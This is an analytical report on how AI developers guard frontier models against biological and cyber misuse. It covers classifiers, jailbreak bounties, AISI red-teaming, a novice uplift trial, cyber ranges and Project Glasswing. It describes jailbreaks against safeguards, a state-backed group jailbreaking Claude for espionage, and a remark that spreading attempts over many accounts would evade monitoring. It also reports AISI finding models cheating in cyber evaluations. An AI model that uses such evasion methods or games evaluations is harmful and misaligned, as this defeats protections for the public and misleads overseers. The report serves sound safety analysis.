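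Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and concluded that making these weapons takes a long time, demands skill and often fails, so a model would add to the danger mostly by helping repeatedly over a long project. It therefore focused the protections on universal jailbreaks that could supply such help from start to finish. It did not design them to stop narrow jailbreaks, misuse unrelated to these weapons, or attempts to extract a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold included the other three kinds.

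Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed. A slower monitoring system reviewed conversations afterwards, and outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Before launch, Anthropic also ran a bounty for jailbreaks that got past the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it continued the bounty on Opus 4. The bounty and other red-teaming revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it identified fixes for them. It planned to respond to each new jailbreak it learned of by generating many similar examples and retraining the classifiers within days or weeks.

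Under this plan, Anthropic would probably fix any one jailbreak before the end of a weapons project that needed a model's help for many months. The plan offers less protection against someone who collects most of the answers in the first few days. Anthropic said it was uncertain how long an attacker would need access, so it did not know how much protection a fix within weeks would provide.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

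OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product with that rating for biological risk. In August the company gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system.

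Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to extract dangerous information from ChatGPT agent before its launch. VentureBeat reported that the model could pull together published literature on modifying and creating biological threats, and that this influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI then screened all traffic. One classifier caught 96% of content related to biology, and a second, reasoning-based system caught 84% of content about weapons. If the second figure applies only to what the first classifier passes on, the two together would catch about 81%, enough to flag a long project but not every question.

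AISI had begun testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Its testers had advantages that no ordinary attacker has. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they had access to unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the monitoring system's written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off the automatic bans that would normally have interrupted them.

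AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of the weaknesses were configuration faults in the product that let malicious content in or out without triggering any check, and OpenAI corrected them. Others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. It also strengthened its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and with automated tools. OpenAI added more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns.

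According to OpenAI, AISI considered the complete system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then required sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI's case thus depended on monitoring as well as on the difficulty of the jailbreak. It is less convincing for an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts, because no single account would collect enough warnings to stand out.

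Davies, whose AISI team worked with both companies, warned against assuming that the problem was nearly solved. His team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Each time defenders improved, the team developed more sophisticated attacks.

Outside reactions to ChatGPT agent were mixed. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for its extensive external testing. Another commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that its framework requires for a High model. Those controls matter because someone who steals a model's parameters does not need a jailbreak to misuse it.

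### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

After the launch, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same rewards but required that the prompt not trigger moderation. This requirement matched what AISI's work had shown, since a jailbreak that alerts the developer each time is much less useful to an attacker.

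In April 2026 OpenAI reduced the challenge to five biology questions and limited it to GPT-5.5 running in Codex Desktop, a coding application (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July it turned these separate contests into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The increase may mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI had more to lose from one. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

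### The cost to biologists

The 2025 classifiers blocked a narrow class of content and inconvenienced few people. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. It concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It also cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which such a model could accelerate.

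Harmful requests in biology are often hard to distinguish from useful ones. Researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a dangerous task as research of this kind. A classifier that blocks nearly the whole subject has to make this distinction far less often than a precise one.

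Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until the precise classifier was ready, but it estimated that this would delay general access by weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with a broad classifier that restricted biology users but let everyone else use the model without waiting. This allowed the company to start selling the model at once. The choice was also defensible on safety grounds, because the broad classifier erred towards blocking in the field where letting a harmful request through could be catastrophic.

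On 7 August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give clinicians more support.

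The company checked that the new classifier would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how often it missed such research. The 85% figure therefore measures the benefit to users, but not whether the change made misuse easier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

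Anthropic offers these users trusted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field more permissive safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Such vetting tends to favour established institutions. For Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic granted exemptions only to organisations that it already had a relationship with and that could demonstrate their legitimacy, basic security and a record of following its usage policy. A new laboratory with a legitimate need for the model could fail to meet those conditions.

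## How much biological help there is to guard against

Turning biologists away is justified only if an attacker could get substantial help from a model without safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence, a randomised trial in which novices tried to do the laboratory work themselves. Most of the other evidence comes from written or computer-based tests, or from experts' opinions of a model's answers.

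### The laboratory trial

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

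The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what someone with a working jailbreak could have gained at the time.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the success rate for each task.

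| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference in the table is large enough to rule out chance. The difference in cell growth came closest, and it was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with models, 63% without). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

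Low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis, so Hong and colleagues added one that pooled the results from all five tasks. It estimated that access to models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with roughly an 85% chance that the models helped at all. This result deserves less weight than one from an analysis they had committed to beforehand.

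### What nine successes can show

Nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two more in either group would have changed the comparison. On the main measure, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates with and without the models runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it was, or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

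The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the group with models, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

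The trial does count against a very large effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. In reflections published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, one of the trial's authors writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also gave researchers a measured success rate for novices without AI, which they previously had to guess.

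A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. The virus they made is also considered simpler to build than some that cause disease.

On the other hand, an attacker could have more than 156 hours and might use the models better. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help show what went wrong in an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

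Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND, later studied the participants' notebooks and conversations and revised the explanation of why they failed. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examines the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before joining them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked manual skill.

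Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded at the bench, compared with 21% of all 56. The true bench success rate could be lower than 41%, since people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. But the models' wrong advice explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

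No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four frontier models while it was running. A METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

### Tests on paper and on screen

The quicker tests show much larger effects. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows skill at related laboratory problems, not knowledge of weapons. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model must pick every correct one. With only four statements, a random guess would succeed about one time in sixteen.

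About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in their own specialities in early 2025, and by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Since 2025, developers have no longer been able to argue that a model is safe because it does worse than experts on tests like this. However, a model that beats experts at answering questions may still be of little use to a novice.

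Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, directly tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, did longer tasks, mostly one each, either with models or without.

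Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%.

The study's results on the written tests come from only ten people, everyone knew whether they had access to a model, and a few participants found some of the questions online. But the effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The more important difference from the laboratory trial is that success in this study meant giving correct answers, which a novice can copy into a form without understanding them. A laboratory procedure can fail at any step for reasons that the novice doesn't know to describe to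 the model.

Almost 90% of the participants said safeguards caused them little difficulty in getting dual-use information. However, they used models from mid-2025, which predated some later classifiers, and developers choose not to block a lot of dual-use information.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had run its own trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the trial among the tests behind the model's precautionary ASL-3 protections. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable. They point out that earlier studies of this type had as few as 8 to 10 participants and usually tested one model, although an attacker could combine several. The Opus 4 trial was a reasonable basis for a precaution, but it measured the quality of plans without requiring anyone to carry them out.

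The weakest evidence comes from the impressions of experts who question models themselves. They can recognise a dangerous answer, but their alarm does not show what someone without their training could do with it. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times report from April in which biosecurity specialists described detailed and disturbing answers from widely available chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

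### Anthropic's judgements on its 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applies the company's two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident of this. It judges that the model does not reach CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic believes Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

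These two conclusions are compatible because the CB-2 threshold is about whether a model can replace a rare specialist. A model that falls short of it can still be dangerous by making an expert team faster and more likely to succeed. Anthropic therefore restricted Fable 5's biology functions even though the model had not crossed the threshold.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, designed a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialists. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

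Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise had six teams, all using the model, so it cannot show how big that advantage would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

In another trial, five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing what they would need. Every plan had critical gaps. Red-teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, proposed needlessly complicated designs, and carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them. Some of its errors would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. Anthropic did not test any of the designs in a laboratory.

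Some of these weaknesses may be temporary. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software around the model will reduce invented references and help it keep track of constraints over long sessions.

Anthropic has made similar judgements since. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up those who already had the expertise.

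### Whether lack of skill still protects

Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. People learn to diagnose failed experiments by doing experiments, and scientists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Few people have the skill and materials for an attack and also want to kill. David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people do not want to commit terrorism.

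The laboratory trial supports this view overall, since about 94% of the participants failed even with materials supplied. But one result is evidence against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a poor safeguard. An attacker can also pay others to do parts of the work. The barrier is real, but it consists of many separate skills, and a novice can learn some of them in weeks.

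It is harder to establish how many people are trying. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article from September 2026, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. The article also reports that many scientists nevertheless think existing measures are sufficient. HLTH (2026) reported that in June the company had cited "reason for concern about well-resourced malicious actors attempting to gain uplift". Outsiders cannot check either of Anthropic's statements against its records. A question to a chatbot also reveals little about whether the person asking could or would act on the answer.

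### What follows for a release decision

To separate the points in dispute, suppose that N people attempt an attack, each with a probability p of succeeding without AI, and that a jailbroken model multiplies p by r. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then N × p × (r − 1). The laboratory trial estimated r for novices using mid-2025 models on simplified tasks. It could not estimate N, and p for a complete attack must be well below the internet group's 6.6% success rate, which was achieved with materials provided.

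People who stress hands-on skill are saying p is tiny for novices. If they are right, a jailbreak in a novice's hands adds little danger, and a developer has weak grounds for withholding a model for that reason. But the same argument implies that trained people are more worrying, because they already have the skills the model can't supply. Anthropic's tests are consistent with this, since users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. These attackers are few, but they are harder to exclude because they can pass for legitimate researchers. A state might avoid the safeguards altogether. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model's abilities, for example by stealing its parameters.

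The opposing argument is that r is rising faster than researchers can measure it, and that the harm from one success could be vast. Both claims are plausible, and they justify building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. METR's author recommends this because classifiers take months to develop, and using them early lets a developer reduce the number of harmless questions they block. But the argument alone would rule out almost every release, because no affordable trial can exclude a small uplift, and one can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any benefit. A developer has to compare the reduction in risk with the harm the restriction does to medicine and research.

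It also matters whether the developer can reverse the decision. METR's author thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if the model stays on the developer's servers and misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards when results from the next trial arrive. The developer can't tighten the safeguards on an open-weight model after release, so the evidence has to come first. For models on the developer's own servers, an uplift of 1.4 with wide uncertainty is enough to justify classifiers that inconvenience few people. Withholding such a model from everyone would require evidence that it helps much more than this, or that attackers can reliably defeat its safeguards.

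## February to May 2026: cyber ability becomes a reason to withhold a model

Tests of cyber ability are more realistic than tests of biological ability. A model that breaks into a simulated company network runs the same kinds of commands it would run against a real one. In spring 2026, these tests showed a steep rise in what models could do without human guidance. OpenAI kept selling its models to the public and checked the identity of users who wanted the riskier functions. Anthropic withheld one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public.

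### What AISI measured

One of AISI's two kinds of cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. They include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacks on encryption. AISI estimates that expert-level tasks typically require at least ten years of experience. No model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

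OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. In a comparison AISI published on 30 April, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many machines. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find flaws, steal credentials, move through about 20 machines in four separate parts of the network, and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

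| Model | When AISI published the result | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5, second report | 13 May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 13 May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

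The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from different reports. Willison (2026) linked to the first report on the day it came out. The second report, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives the current figure of 3 of 10. Shah (2026) dates that report to 13 May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI does not explain the change, and one extra success is no evidence that the model had improved.

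Ten attempts are too few to rank the leading models. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 6 against 3 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The advance over earlier models is clearer. Opus 4.6, released in February, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack.

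### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

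The trend does not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one of the models before Mythos Preview keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's tests on general software tasks imply 4.2 months. The upper end of the trend is much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not measure the limit of its ability. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The cap keeps results comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do. On the ranges, where AISI allowed 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that cap.

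According to The Decoder, AISI sees the growth in cyber ability as a by-product of general improvement in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If so, a developer can't easily avoid the problem by leaving hacking out of training, because the skills customers pay for also make the model a better attacker.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges had no active defenders and lacked security software that many companies use. AISI did not penalize models for setting off alarms, and it gave them network access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

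With no alarms, an attacker can retry without consequences until one attempt succeeds, so a success rate of 3 in 10 is nearly as good as 10 in 10. On a network with a competent security team, the same rate is worth less, because each failed attempt may lead the defenders to shut the attacker out.

Two later projects tested models under harder conditions. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated networks in which an attacker has to use each captured machine to reach the next. Frontier models were much better at the early break-ins than at sustaining an attack across the network. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, the machines under attack had defences, and models could sometimes alter their malicious code to get past them. Defensive software alone may therefore not stop such a model. Neither result establishes how a model would fare against people who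 notice an intrusion and respond to it.

Models can also score points by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model got a high score.

### A real espionage campaign

Anthropic had already described a real attack in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

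Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. It mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They also made roughly four to six important decisions in each operation, such as when to move from scanning to attack and which data to take. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

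This account comes from Anthropic, whose own model was misused, and the company did not publish the technical traces that outsiders would have needed to confirm it. The 80 to 90% is a share of the work, and the remaining decisions may have been disproportionately important. A state-backed group also has skilled hackers. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI helps capable attackers work faster and on more targets than it is evidence that AI lets novices carry out espionage. But the campaign took place several months before Mythos Preview, using a model that anyone could buy, and that model's safeguards had failed.

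### OpenAI starts with GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cyber capability. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, as it had for ChatGPT agent in biology the previous summer. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the company's first to hit "high" for cybersecurity. His announcement did not mention that the rating was precautionary.

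OpenAI released the model despite the rating. It trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. High-risk requests went to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

Security professionals were likely to be in that share, since testing a client's network looks much like attacking it. OpenAI therefore began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered enhanced cyber functions to users who verified their identity, and set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it added further tiers. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model specially trained for cyber work. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security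 teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux,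 which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

The model could often exploit flaws as well as find them. Anthropic claims that the model produced a working exploit at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases (Quartz, 2026). The findings led the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, to call a meeting with the heads of banks.

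No written rule forced Anthropic to hold the model back, because its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

Anthropic instead gave access to a group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

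### What the defenders found

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

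Anthropic reported that in its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms had examined 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. The model was therefore good at finding flaws but tended to overrate their severity. Even if only 62% of all 6,202 deserved the rating, about 3,900 would be high or critical.

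Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. The company pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had only just begun, and that some maintainers patch flaws without a public notice.

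The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and simply said "trust us". Anthropic has a good reason to keep a flaw secret while it remains open, because publishing it would help attackers, but that reason no longer applies once a patch is widely in use. The record has not become much easier to check since Schneier wrote. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's public lists. One contained 82 entries from the main international catalogue of flaws and another only 70, and VulnCheck could not reconcile the lists with Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes. Patches without a public notice may account for some of the missing fixes, but they don't explain why the lists disagree with each other. VulnCheck still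 considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

### The condition for a general release

Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less risky Opus model. In May it wrote that "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June it said again that it had not yet developed them, and added that they would have to be precise as well as strong, because cyber skills are dual use.

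The condition concerned only the safeguards, so Anthropic could meet it before the partners had fixed most of the known flaws. It set no figure for how long a jailbreak should take to find or how much it should unlock. A week after the June statement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

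### Whether a head start helps

The argument for giving defenders the model first is that they search for the same flaws as attackers. If the maker of a widely used program finds a flaw first and distributes a patch, attackers can't use the flaw against anyone who installs the patch. Releasing the model to everyone at once would give attackers an advantage, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must write a patch, test it and persuade millions of users to update. Giving early access to a few makers of basic software also protects many organisations that never use the model themselves. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

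How much this achieves depends on how long the head start lasts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but AISI's measurements suggest less time. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On its narrower tasks, it ranked GLM-5.2, released in June, level with Opus 4.6, released in February. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, after one or two of the usual 90-day patching periods. That is enough time to fix many flaws in software whose makers respond quickly, but probably not enough for hospitals and utilities that run old systems and seldom update them.

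GPT-5.5 shortened the head start further. It was already on general sale when AISI found it comparable to Mythos Preview, about three weeks after Glasswing began. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that a smaller and cheaper model could match both if the user gave it more guidance. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to be so cautious or, without offering evidence, that it might have limited access because it was short of computing power.

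Sceptics also argue that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe, as the research organisation Epoch AI noted in its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that withholding Mythos Preview was pointless, because break-ins can stay hidden for months and OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, although AISI found a universal jailbreak for them. The stronger objection is that Anthropic's restriction could delay attackers only until another company released a similar model with weaker protection.

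### Who is left outside

Project Glasswing also let a private company choose whom to protect first. Its launch partners were mostly very large American firms. Several, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they gained a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. After the free credits run out, the model costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A large bank can easily afford that, but it is a serious expense for a volunteer project without a grant.

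At first the partners also had to keep what they learned inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this because they feared exposing unfixed flaws and becoming targets. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Amodei in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. The previous week, Anthropic had begun telling partners that they could share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. Quartz reports that banks with access had been passing findings to regional and community banks that lacked it.

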